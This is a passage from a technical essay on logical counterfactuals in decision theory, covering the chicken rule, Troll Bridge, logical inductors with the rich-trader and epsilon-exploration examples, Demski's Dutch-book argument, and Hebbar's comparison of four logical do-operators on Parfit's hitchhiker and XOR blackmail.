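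But the chicken rule works by keeping the agent from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen found this unappealing and did not know whether an agent that could delete the rule from its own code would keep it. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities, and it doesn't help an agent evaluate someone else's options, as with the program that always returns "Low".

*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* argues that the rule can fail even for the agent's own options. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and brain scans prove that it will picture only 5. If it chose 10, it would have pictured 10, so supposing that it chooses 10 leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. The post argues that the rule does not apply, because the scans concern what the agent pictures, not what it chooses. This is wrong for an agent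 with an oracle, because the two facts together prove that it will not choose 10. The rule therefore applies, and sound axioms cannot prove both facts. The objection is stronger against an agent with a limited search, which might find a spurious payoff before it finds the proof that triggers the rule. The post also fairly points out that the rule avoids one kind of contradiction without explaining what would happen if the agent chose differently.

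### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem shows that an agent protected against the five-and-ten mistake can still reach a strange conclusion. Demski's 2019 post *Troll Bridge* credits the results mainly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent must decide whether to cross a bridge, which a troll will blow up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, crossing yields −10 if PA is inconsistent and +10 otherwise, and staying put yields 0. The agent reasons in PA and takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove.

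1. Suppose the agent crosses, and suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. The agent would cross only if PA also proved that crossing yields something better, such as +10.
3. Crossing cannot yield both, and the agent does cross, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10.
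6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

The agent can also prove that staying put yields 0, so it stays put. But PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so the troll would have left the bridge alone.

One reader of the post argued that the agent is sane to refuse to cross. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea, which would amount to proving that its own axioms are consistent. Only inconsistent axioms allow such a proof, so if the agent did cross, the bridge really would blow up.

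Demski agrees that an agent that acts only on proof has good reason not to cross, since it cannot prove the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would have blown up seems wrong. The agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent, when it should arguably be unsure what would happen. Demski compares this to a chess player who rejects a move because only a mad player would make it. If the player has not first worked out where the move leads, the move may seem mad only because the player never makes it.

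The defence is harder to sustain in a version with probabilities. This agent takes the act with the highest expected payoff, but its own chicken rule makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. A similar argument from Löb's theorem makes the agent certain that crossing is bad. It would refuse even if it stood to lose only 0.000001 from an explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing. An agent weighing the risk that its logic is inconsistent would cross at those stakes unless it thought inconsistency almost certain. An agent built on a logical inductor could cross safely many times, then discover the argument and stop.

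The results also depend on how well the troll's trigger fits the agent. In the simplest version, an agent that adds "PA is consistent" to its axioms can prove that crossing yields +10, so it crosses. But a troll that checked the enlarged set of axioms for inconsistency would stop this agent in the same way.

According to Demski, proof-based agents seem to need some form of the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but Troll Bridge exploits that rule. He also suggests that proof-based decision theory is a kind of evidential decision theory (EDT). The agent adds "I cross" to what it knows and works out what follows, as an EDT agent in the smoking lesion problem treats smoking as evidence about its health.

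In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes separating what the agent can prove about crossing from its estimate of what would happen if it crossed. The agent could then expect a good outcome from crossing even when it supposes that PA proves crossing is bad. It would still cross, which blocks the argument. Demski had not yet built such an agent. The proposal also needs a source for the estimate other than the proofs. One candidate is a diagram of what depends on what.

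### Drawing the diagram by hand

Soares and Fallenstein's graph-based construction adapts a standard way of formalising causal decision theory (CDT). In a causal graph, each node stands for a fact, and arrows run from causes to effects. To consider an act, a CDT agent cuts the arrows into the node for its act, sets the node to that act and works out what changes downstream. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, no arrow connects the two players' acts, so a CDT agent treats its twin's act as fixed.

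A logical graph adds a node for the output of the algorithm A, with arrows to both players' acts. Setting this node changes both acts together, so the agent cooperates. The agent needs no proof that A returns either act, so the five-and-ten mistake does not arise. Troll Bridge is also easy if the graph has no arrow from the agent's act to the consistency of arithmetic, but whoever draws the graph has to decide to leave that arrow out.

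The modeller must first decide which parts of the world count as outputs of A. A detailed physical description contains only transistors or neurons, so the modeller has to identify the algorithm they run. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose code is written in another language or deliberately obscured. Levinstein and Soares accept that a full specification of functional decision theory (FDT) would need a theory of how similar two algorithms are.

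Exact copies are easier to model than imperfect ones. Suppose an opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein want a graph in which the opponent's act depends on both the agent's algorithm and a source of chance. With this graph, the agent still cooperates. If the modeller leaves out the arrow from the algorithm to the opponent, the opponent's act stays fixed and the agent defects. Soares and Fallenstein offer no general rule for when to draw that arrow.

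The modeller must also decide which way each arrow runs. In a causal graph, timing and experiments can help settle this. For example, moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather, so the arrow does not run from the needle to the weather. Logical facts have no dates, and nobody can experiment on them. If program B always returns the opposite of program A, then each output follows from the other. Even if B's code refers to A, the arrow need not run from A to B, because someone could rewrite both programs so that A refers to B without changing what either returns. Other programs may be correlated with the agent's without referring to it, or may rely on an imperfect model of it. Soares and Fallenstein could not say which of these should change when the agent's output does.

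*Operationalizing FDT*, the 2026 post that compares ways of changing an entry in such a diagram, also takes the diagram as given. Proof search needs no diagram, but the spurious proofs show that what follows logically from an act can differ from what would happen if the agent took it. Soares and Fallenstein asked which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm returned something it does not return, and how that failure would affect other algorithms. They were not sure these questions have meaningful answers.

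## Does a theory of logical uncertainty supply the missing counterfactuals?

A proof-based agent can use only what it can prove, and a graph-based agent needs someone to draw its graph. Another approach starts from the agent's uncertainty about what it will do. While it is still deliberating, the agent can give each act a probability and estimate how well it would fare given each one. This requires sensible probabilities for claims about programs the agent has not finished running, including its own.

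Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about mathematical truths, because it requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. An agent that obeyed the rule perfectly would have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that an agent with limited computing power can meet.

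### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

The standard treats probabilities as prices in a market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the agent posts a price for every sentence, and a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly outputs what it has proved.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling based on the prices so far. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day *n* is at most polynomial in *n*. Its orders must also change smoothly as prices change, because some sentences are about the market itself. For example, the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, in which case buyers profit; otherwise it is false and sellers profit. If traders switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price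 balances the market, but if they switch smoothly, some price does.

A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount. More exactly, each day its holdings have a value in every world (assignment of truth values) consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, are bounded below but not above. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day gains 50 cents on every share once the theorem prover publishes the sentence.

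Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader spends $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once the theorem prover publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover. Their algorithm pools the traders, limits how much each can lose, and sets prices at which the pool has almost nothing to gain by trading. It is far too slow for practical use. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, calls logical induction a partial solution.

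### Where logical inductors must agree

In every logical inductor, the price of each sentence converges to a limit. The limit is 1 for a sentence that the axioms prove, since otherwise a trader could keep buying it at a discount forever, and 0 for a sentence that they refute. Logical inductors also learn patterns long before proofs are found. If no efficient method predicts distant digits of pi, they eventually assign each possible digit a probability of about 10%. If a program always returns 0, 1 or 2, the sum of their probabilities for the three outputs converges to 1, even while they cannot determine which output is correct.

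Two logical inductors with the same axioms end up agreeing about every provable or refutable sentence, however different their early prices were. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a market can still be a logical inductor even if all its prices on day 23 are ruined. If logical counterfactuals were provable or refutable sentences, the logical induction criterion would settle them.

The criterion is looser about undecidable sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute. The limiting price of such a sentence must be above 0 by at least *C* × 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *k* is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and *C* is a positive constant, and below 1 by a similar margin. Within these bounds, one inductor may settle on 30% and another on 60%, as long as each price is consistent with that inductor's other prices. *Betting on what is neither verifiable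 nor falsifiable* (2024) presents another market-based approach and criticises logical induction for ignoring the internal structure of undecidable sentences when generalising about them.

The main difficulty for a choosing agent is with conditional probabilities rather than undecidable sentences, because anyone can find out what a program returns by running it until it stops. Garrabrant and colleagues define conditional probabilities by the usual ratio and prove that a logical inductor conditioned on a sentence is itself a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that sentence.

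This guarantee is empty when the axioms refute the sentence. Adding the sentence then makes the axioms inconsistent, so eventually no consistent world remains in which to value traders' holdings. After that, no trader can gain, so any prices meet the criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed reasoning about logical counterfactuals as an open problem and illustrated it with Fermat's last theorem. A mathematician who was asked in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false would have mentioned non-modular elliptic curves. After the proof in 1994, "1 = 2" was also a logically valid answer, because anything follows from a contradiction. The researchers thought a logical inductor's answers from before the proof were likely to be reasonable, but they could not guarantee it. The same problem arises when an agent asks what would follow from an act it will not take.

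### The rich trader

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, gave an example in which this freedom changes what an agent does. Each day, an agent takes either 5 or 10, and its utility is the number it takes divided by ten. It consults a logical inductor and takes 5 if its expected utility is higher given 5 than given 10, and otherwise takes 10. For some logical inductors, the agent always takes 5, although one would hope that it eventually learns to take 10.

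The construction uses conditional contracts, which the parties cancel, returning all stakes, if the condition turns out to be false. It works as follows:

1. One trader starts with most of the market's wealth.
2. Each day, it bets that the utility will be about 0.5 if the agent takes 5, and about 0 if the agent takes 10.
3. No other trader is rich enough to move these prices much, so the inductor's expectations are about 0.5 and 0.
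4. The agent takes 5 and receives 0.5.
5. The bets on 5 were accurate, so the rich trader loses nothing on them. It also loses nothing on 10, because those contracts are cancelled.
6. The next day it is as rich as before and makes the same bets.

A trader that knows 10 is worth 1 cannot profit from this knowledge, because its own contracts on 10 are cancelled too.

Now suppose most of the wealth belongs to a trader that correctly bets on a utility of 1 if the agent takes 10. The agent then takes 10 every day. Both markets meet the criterion, yet one inductor assigns an expected utility of 0 to taking 10 and the other assigns 1. Their agents have the same utility function and rule for choosing, but they act differently forever. More computing time does not help, because an agent that never takes 10 gets no evidence about the utility of doing so.

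The example shows that the criterion can fail to select the correct answer even when one clearly exists. Anyone who reads the definition of the utility function can see that the first agent is wrong about 10, so the example does not show that the counterfactual is indeterminate.

In a discussion of the post, one reader argued that proof-based agents with an oracle avoid the mistake, so the fault seemed to come from approximating ideal reasoning. Sam Eisenstat, whose results Troll Bridge is based on, replied that a logical inductor can avoid it here too, if it gives probability 1 to everything already proved and respects simple logical connections between sentences. It is easy to prove that if the agent takes 10, its utility is 1. Such an inductor therefore gives probability 0 to "the agent takes 10 and its utility is 0", so the rich trader cannot hold the expectation down.

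Eisenstat did not think this removed the real problem. The simple utility function stands in for cases where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each act leads to and must generalise from experience. A company choosing between two suppliers, for example, cannot prove which one will deliver on time. He also noted that the rich trader is a worst case, which researchers consider because the ordinary behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse.

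Another reader suggested adding, before each decision, traders with enough money to keep the probability of every act above some minimum. Eisenstat answered that this would not hurt the rich trader, because its contracts on 10 are cancelled whenever the agent takes 5, however probable the market had made 10. The rich trader can lose money on those contracts only if the agent sometimes actually takes 10. Benson-Tilsen likewise thought that a scheme for training inductors on the acts an agent really takes would probably suffer from spurious counterfactuals.

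### Learning by exploring

Epsilon exploration makes the agent sometimes take each act. Before comparing expected utilities, Garrabrant's agent checks whether the inductor gives any act a probability below a small number ε (epsilon), and if so, takes that act. This works like the chicken rule, with a low probability in place of a proof. Because the agent sometimes takes 10, the rich trader has to pay out on its false bets and loses its influence. In the end, the agent takes 10 on all but at most a fraction ε of the days.

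The exploration rule can be very harmful for an agent that makes many decisions, since some acts are disastrous even if taken only once. Demski points out that an exploring agent with a button that destroys the world would eventually press it. Garrabrant saw a larger problem. The same act may have different consequences depending on whether the agent took it because it looked best or because the exploration rule required it, especially if someone is predicting the agent.

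Garrabrant's second utility function shows the difference. The agent gets a small reward for taking 10 and a much larger one for being predicted to take 5:

Utility = (number taken + 100 × probability the inductor gave to 5) / 1000

This is like Newcomb's problem with a predictor who knows only what the agent knows. Suppose ε is 1%, and that the inductor's probabilities match the agent's habits but do not reveal when it will explore. Leaving out the division by 1,000, the payoffs are as follows:

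| The agent's habit | Payoff if it takes 5 today | Payoff if it takes 10 today |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 5 on 99% of days | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| Takes 10 on 99% of days | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

Whatever its habit, the agent finds that taking 10 earns it 5 more than taking 5. It learns to take 10 and usually receives 11, although it would usually receive 104 if it habitually took 5.

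A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would say that the agent has learned the right lesson, because the prediction is already fixed and 10 is better either way. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) would say that the agent needed to learn what would happen if its algorithm returned 5, but instead learned what happens when a random event overrides the algorithm. Exploration therefore gives the agent definite answers, but in this case they answer the question a CDT agent asks. They resemble the results of the randomised trials that MacDermott and colleagues described as a way to estimate the probabilities for CDT. Two exploring agents may therefore come to agree partly because their method of learning is already biased towards CDT.

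The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. The opponent cannot foresee a random defection, so defecting earns more and the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection. A predictor much more powerful than the agent could foresee even its explorations, so choosing 5 while exploring would earn the large reward, and the agent's experience would favour 5. What an agent learns by exploring depends on how well others can predict its explorations.

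In a 2021 paper, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a related result about value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates how much reward each act brings. Such an agent can settle on a policy only if the policy is ratifiable, meaning that every act it prescribes is the best one for an agent that follows it. A policy of taking 5 is not ratifiable, because an agent that follows it would gain by taking 10.

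An agent could instead explore at an early stage of its reasoning, before it has worked out much about itself. This only postpones the difficulty, because at later stages the agent knows which act it will take and again gives every other act a negligible probability.

### A case that exploration does not fix

In some problems, even an agent that explores never gets to test what it believes about an act. Demski's 2019 essay *CDT=EDT=UDT* gives an example, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The small box contains $100 and the large one can contain $1,000. A perfect predictor first simulates the agent in front of two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the real agent also finds two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes both, the real agent finds the large box empty.

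If a rich trader bets that taking both full boxes would be catastrophic, the agent takes only the large box and receives $1,000. If the trader instead bets that taking both would be wonderful, the simulated agent takes both, so the real agent usually finds the large box empty and leaves with $100. In that case, the real agent sees two full boxes only on days when exploration is about to make it take one.

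Neither trader's bet is ever tested, because the real agent never takes both boxes after finding them full. Whenever the agent would do so, the predictor has already emptied the large box. Both agents use logical inductors and have the same values and exploration rule, but one usually earns ten times as much as the other.

Demski noticed that the agent has evidence it could use to learn what taking both boxes leads to. It can run its own program on the observation "both boxes are full" and find that it would take both. It can also observe that the large box is empty whenever its program gives that answer. Demski had not found an algorithm that learns from this evidence. For problems of this kind, more reflection might reduce the difference between the two agents.

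### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argued that looking too hard for a correct procedure for logical counterfactuals had misled people. He compared the subject to probability theory, which requires the probabilities of rain and no rain tomorrow to add up to 1 but doesn't determine what they are. On his subjective theory, many different beliefs about counterfactuals can be rational, and the theorist's task is to find the few constraints they must all satisfy.

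The main constraint in the weakest version, which Demski calls permissive, is that if C(*X*|*B*) and *B* are both true, then *X* is true. Here C(*X*|*B*) means "if *B* were the case, *X* would be the case". An agent can therefore test a belief about an act by taking the act. The permissive version has no exploration rule, and the agent experiments only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it gives up to get it.

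Demski rejected this version after considering a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box and up to $10 in the large one. Let *p* be the agent's probability that it will one-box. He compared two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Expected payoff of one-boxing | Expected payoff of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Only physical effects count | $10 × *p* | $1 + $10 × *p* |
| The prediction follows the choice | $10 | $1 |

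Suppose the physical hypothesis dominates at first and *p* is one half, so the agent expects $5 from one-boxing and $6 from two-boxing. It one-boxes, perhaps as an experiment, and receives $10, as the second hypothesis predicted. But the agent now reasons that the large box was full, so two-boxing would have earned it $11. Nothing corrects this belief, because the agent did not two-box. Traders who had bet on $1 for two-boxing probably lose their money, because bets on these counterfactuals, unlike conditional contracts, stay open when the agent one-boxes.

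If Demski is right, agents that start with either hypothesis could keep it forever under the permissive theory. He did not prove this and invited others to check it. Eisenstat at one point argued that the physical hypothesis is reasonable here for an agent that thinks the predictor rewards one-boxing only when the agent does it as an experiment.

### The betting argument for agreement

Demski's main objection to the permissive theory is a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent willingly accepts but that together lose it money whatever happens. He argued that an agent is vulnerable to one whenever its counterfactual expectation for an act differs from its conditional expectation, which is what it would expect if it learned that it had taken the act.

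For example, the undecided agent with the physical hypothesis has a counterfactual expectation of $6 for two-boxing. Its conditional expectation is $1, because it knows the predictor is perfect. A bookmaker offers it a ticket that pays $6 minus the contents of the boxes if it two-boxes, and nothing if it one-boxes.

1. Before choosing, the agent values the ticket using its ordinary conditional probabilities. Given that it two-boxes, the ticket pays $5. There is a 50% chance of that, so the ticket is worth $2.50, and the agent buys it for $2.
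2. While it is choosing, the agent uses its counterfactual expectations. If it two-boxed, it would expect $6 from the boxes, so the ticket would pay nothing on average. If it one-boxed, the ticket would also pay nothing.
3. The bookmaker offers $1 for the ticket, and the agent sells it. It has lost $1 whichever act it takes.

An agent whose two expectations were equal would avoid this loss and would one-box in Newcomb's problem. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a related argument with two scenarios. A CDT agent loses money on average through a single choice in one, and through a series of bets in the other.

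*Dutch-Booking CDT* explains that the agent's loss to the bookmaker is proportional to the probability of the act. If the agent had a 1% chance of two-boxing, the ticket would be worth only 5 cents. If it had no chance of two-boxing, it would have no conditional expectation for that act, and the argument would not apply. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski acknowledged that all his arguments for equating the two expectations seemed to assume that every act has a nonzero probability.

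This exception can help an agent. In the Cosmic Ray Problem, the conditional expectation for taking the $100 is very low because the agent would take it only if a ray had struck. An agent that correctly believed the $100 was the better choice would disagree with this expectation, but a bookmaker could win almost nothing from that agent.

A commenter on Demski's 2021 post asked why an agent should care about bets that nobody in its environment can offer. Demski agreed that this was a weakness but still valued such arguments because they lead to constraints that are appealing on other grounds. The objection matters for convergence because an agent that never faces such bets has no financial reason to change its counterfactuals.

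Demski prefers a restrictive version of the theory, which requires an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations to converge as it learns, at least where it gets good feedback. It still allows them to differ inside a hypothetical, which he hopes will avoid the failure in Troll Bridge.

If someone completed this version, agents would have much less freedom in their counterfactuals about acts they take fairly often and whose results they can see. They could start with different counterfactuals and still learn to agree. But the constraint barely limits their counterfactuals about acts they never take. Garrabrant's agent can have counterfactual and conditional expectations that are both 0 for taking 10, and it will keep taking 5. Demski's learning results would also need the assumption that the agent is not too afraid of traps, since an agent that thinks an act would be catastrophic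 has good reason never to test it.

Demski suggests that a human supervisor might give an agent feedback about acts it hasn't taken, by correcting its counterfactual expectations when they look badly wrong. The supervisor wouldn't need to check every decision. Two agents with the same supervisor might then come to agree about acts that neither has taken, but they would be learning the supervisor's judgement about those acts. Agents with different supervisors could still disagree.

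## Do rival definitions recommend different actions?

Two agents could understand logical counterfactuals differently and still make the same choice every time, so their disagreement would have no practical effect. Vivek Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* (March 2026) offers a direct way to check whether this happens. It starts from a diagram of what depends on what, like the hand-drawn graphs of 2015, and compares four ways an agent could use the diagram to suppose that its algorithm returns something different.

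### Four versions of one operation

The do-operator models an act in a causal graph by cutting the arrows into the act's node and setting the node's value. The logical do-operator does the same to a node for the output of the agent's algorithm.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) never has to decide what to do about observations of things downstream of its act. Those things lie in the future, so it cannot have observed them. In a logical graph it can. By the time Parfit's hitchhiker is in town and deciding whether to pay, she has already seen a result of what her algorithm returns. She can keep this observation when she imagines refusing, or she can forget it. She can also cut the arrows into the output node or leave them in place. These two choices give four versions of the operator:

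| | Keeps downstream observations | Forgets downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| **Cuts incoming arrows** | Cut only | Cut and forget |
| **Leaves incoming arrows** | Plain conditioning | Forget only |

In every version, the agent finishes by conditioning on the output it is considering. Plain conditioning is evidential decision theory (EDT), and the forget-only version is EDT with some of the agent's updating undone.

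Cutting the arrows matters when some earlier fact influences both the agent's output and something else the agent cares about. If the agent leaves the arrows in place, its output is evidence about the earlier fact and therefore about the other thing. Cutting them removes both connections.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Hebbar's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, rescue is worth 1,000 and paying the driver costs 1. Arrows run from the output of the hitchhiker's algorithm to the rescue and to the payment. Suppose that the driver is almost never wrong. (If she could never be wrong, a hitchhiker who kept her observation would have to imagine being in town and refusing, which would be a contradiction.) The hitchhiker is now in town and compares her options:

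| Version | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut only | 999 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| Plain conditioning | 999 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| Cut and forget | About 999 | About 0 | Pay |
| Forget only | About 999 | About 0 | Pay |

A hitchhiker who keeps the observation "I am in town" treats the rescue as certain whatever she does, so paying only loses her 1. If she forgets the observation, she has to work out again whether the driver would have rescued her. When she supposes that her algorithm refuses to pay, she concludes that she would still be in the desert. Cutting the links into her output makes no difference, because nothing upstream of it affects the rescue except through that output.

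Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT gets the same result in a slightly different way. Their agent uses an observation to decide which output to vary (such as "what my algorithm returns when I am in town") instead of updating on it. In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, an FDT agent that sees both full still imagines that if it took both, it would probably have found the large one empty. It therefore takes only the large box, just as it pays the driver.

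MacDermott and colleagues found that the choice in the transparent Newcomb problem depends only on whether a theory conditions on observations. A functional theory that does so recommends taking both boxes, while functional and evidential theories that do not recommend taking only one. The latter theories ignore every observation, whereas Hebbar's operator discards only what is downstream of the choice.

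Some people will think these grounds don't justify paying once the hitchhiker is safe. Hebbar allows for this view, on which the hitchhiker should pay only if she committed herself to paying earlier, or adopted a general policy of acting as if she had.

### Burning $10 to stay alive

The cut-and-forget and forget-only versions both pay the driver, so separating them takes another kind of problem. It descends from XOR blackmail, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", which means "one or the other but not both". In the version Yudkowsky and Soares give, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true and can foresee how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these holds:

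- She has no termites and will pay.
- She has termites and will refuse.

An EDT agent who receives the letter pays. Given the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means she has them and loses $1,000,000. But agents who pay have termites just as often as agents who refuse, so they give away $1,000 for nothing whenever the letter comes.

Both forgetting versions avoid this mistake. The letter's arrival depends on what the agent's algorithm would do with it, so it is downstream of the algorithm and she forgets it. If she thinks termites are 50% likely, a policy of paying costs $500,500 on average and a policy of refusing costs $500,000, so she refuses.

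A cut-only agent's choice depends on whether she updates on the letter before or after supposing what her algorithm does. If she first supposes that her algorithm pays and then updates on the letter, she concludes that she has no termites, so she pays. If she first updates on the letter and then varies her output while holding her belief about termites fixed, she refuses. MacDermott and colleagues expect a version of FDT that keeps its observations to disagree with EDT here, which is correct if the agent updates on the letter first.

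Hebbar's logical XOR blackmail replaces the letter with a proof. Early in life, before it has considered making any commitments, an agent proves that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. It also finds that burning the money is not upstream of dying. In the simplest graph that fits this case, an unknown mathematical fact M has one arrow to "my algorithm burns the $10" and another to "I die soon". The agent burns the money and lives if M is true, and keeps the money and dies if M is false.

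Suppose that death is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The forget-only agent leaves the arrow from M in place, so it treats its output as evidence about M:

- If it burns the $10, M is true and it lives. It loses $10.
- If it keeps the $10, M is false and it dies. It loses $1,000,000.

The other agent burns the money, but the cut-and-forget agent keeps it. The cut-and-forget agent removes the arrow from M to its output, so it assigns the same probability to dying whichever output it considers. If that probability is one half, burning the money costs $500,010 on average and keeping it costs $500,000. Burning costs $10 more whatever the probability is.

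Both agents' reasoning is somewhat awkward. The forget-only agent spends $10 on something that, by its own account, does nothing to keep it alive. The cut-and-forget agent gives weight to a case in which it burns the money and dies anyway, even though it has proved this cannot happen.

The difference also depends on where the proved statement belongs in the graph. If a forget-only agent drew "exactly one of these will happen" as a consequence of burning and dying, like the letter in the original problem, it would forget the statement. With no other link between the two events, the agent would keep the $10.

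Hebbar is unsure which of these two versions to prefer. The post's best-guess formulation cuts the arrows, but a footnote lets readers leave them in. Hebbar wants a decision theory to capture our "true reasons" for thinking a choice correct, but is unsure whether those reasons concern evidence or logical causation. One commenter replied that this should lead us to ask what it means for a choice to have good consequences, rather than check which theory gives the answers we already like. Hebbar's cases show where two versions disagree, but people with evidential intuitions and people with causal ones can each accept the version that suits them.

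### Can such a case arise?

One response is that no reasonable agent would face logical XOR blackmail. In the original problem, the agent learns about the link between its payment and the termites from a trustworthy letter. But Hebbar thinks FDT and EDT agents should never update their probabilities on observations, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

The Sleeping Beauty problem shows the difficulty. Experimenters toss a fair coin, then wake a woman once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking. On one common view, she should give tails a probability of two thirds when she wakes, because tails leads to more wakings. Suppose that at each waking she can take a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses her stake if it landed heads. An EDT agent expects to make the same choice at both wakings, so she counts a win as $2. If she also gives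 tails a probability of two thirds, she would risk up to $4 at a waking, although before the experiment she would have risked only $2. FDT also lets an agent count the effects of several copies' choices, so it seems to have the same problem.

An agent that never updates can still plan a suitable response to each observation, but it could not learn from a letter that it will either die or burn $10. It would have to deduce this by reasoning alone, and Hebbar finds such a deduction hard to imagine if burning the money has no logical effect on dying. The rule against updating also has a drawback: it requires an arbitrary distinction between doing a sum in one's head and reading the answer from a calculator. Hebbar adds that we might still take the case seriously even if it is impossible, because a judgement about what is correct arguably should not depend on a conceivable situation turning out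 to be impossible.

The two versions would still differ if we dismissed this case. Hebbar expects the forget-only version to be more likely to support evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). ECL is the idea of cooperating with distant agents because one's own choice is evidence about theirs. Suppose an agent and a stranger face the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their algorithms differ, but a fact that influences both, such as how persuasive an argument for cooperation is, makes their choices match 90% of the time.

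A forget-only agent expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. A cut-and-forget agent treats the stranger's choice as fixed and gains 1 by defecting, so it defects. This disagreement requires only a common influence on the two decisions, not a proof about the agent's own death. If the agent modeled the stranger's choice as downstream of its own output, both versions would cooperate.

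### Where the graph could come from

The examples above take the graph as given. Hebbar hopes to derive it from facts about which things are related, because some mathematical facts seem to bring about others. For instance, a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 differ by 2 in exactly two cases (3 and 5, and 27 and 25). Particular facts such as 27 − 25 = 2 seem to explain why the total is two, and it would be odd to think that the total explains those facts.

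The first proposal is to use the agent's own model of the world. An agent with limited computing power needs probabilities for combinations of logical facts anyway, and it can use the relations among those facts as evidence of which way the arrows run. But once the agent knows the answers, the facts have probability 1 or 0 and no longer vary together, so this evidence disappears. The agent would have to rewind its model to a time before it knew the answers, or erase the arguments that convinced it. Hebbar has no specific method for doing this.

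A logical inductor offers a more definite way to rewind, because the agent can look up its prices from an earlier day. But the logical induction criterion allows the prices on any particular early day to be badly wrong. An agent that rewound to such a day would get a useless graph, and two agents with different logical inductors could get different graphs.

Hebbar's third proposal compares proofs. Two facts are related if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their separate shortest proofs combined. For example, if each fact takes 100 lines to prove but 130 lines are enough to prove both, the proofs share 70 lines. Because people can become confident of a statement without a proof, Hebbar would extend the idea to heuristic arguments, which support a conclusion without proving it. An agent that already knew every fact involved could use this method without recreating its earlier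 ignorance. Hebbar would still want to check that the resulting graphs match intuitions about logical causation.

One reader asked how this measure could represent facts that make each other less likely. The reply was that a proof of one fact can never make another fact harder to prove. The measure can therefore show that two facts are related, but not whether one makes the other more or less probable. An agent in logical XOR blackmail would need to learn that another way.

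### Several graphs can fit the same beliefs

All three proposals rely on conditional independence. Two facts are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one gives you no information about the other. A graph implies a set of such relationships. An agent can rule out graphs that conflict with its beliefs, but often more than one remains.

Take Newcomb's problem with three facts: the output of the agent's algorithm, the output of the predictor's model of it, and the contents of box B. Suppose that the agent's output and the contents are related, but independent given the model's output. At least two graphs fit:

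- Agent's output → model's output → contents of the box
- Agent's output ← model's output → contents of the box

Both graphs can reproduce exactly the same probabilities. In the first, an arrow runs from the agent's output to the model's output, so a cut-and-forget agent supposes that the contents change with its output, and it one-boxes. In the second, the arrow runs the other way. The agent cuts it, treats the contents as fixed, and two-boxes for an extra $1,000. A forget-only agent one-boxes with either graph. Two cut-and-forget agents with the same beliefs and values can therefore act differently because they drew one arrow in opposite directions.

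Hebbar acknowledges that relationships of this kind do not always determine a single graph, but replies that real graphs are rich enough for an agent to find the evidence it needs. *A simple rule for causation*, which Hebbar posted in February 2026, explains how. If something is related to A but unrelated to B, then A is not upstream of B. For example, laziness affects whether people carry umbrellas but is unrelated to rain, so carrying umbrellas does not cause rain. If a long search finds nothing that is related to A and unrelated to B, this is evidence that A causes B.

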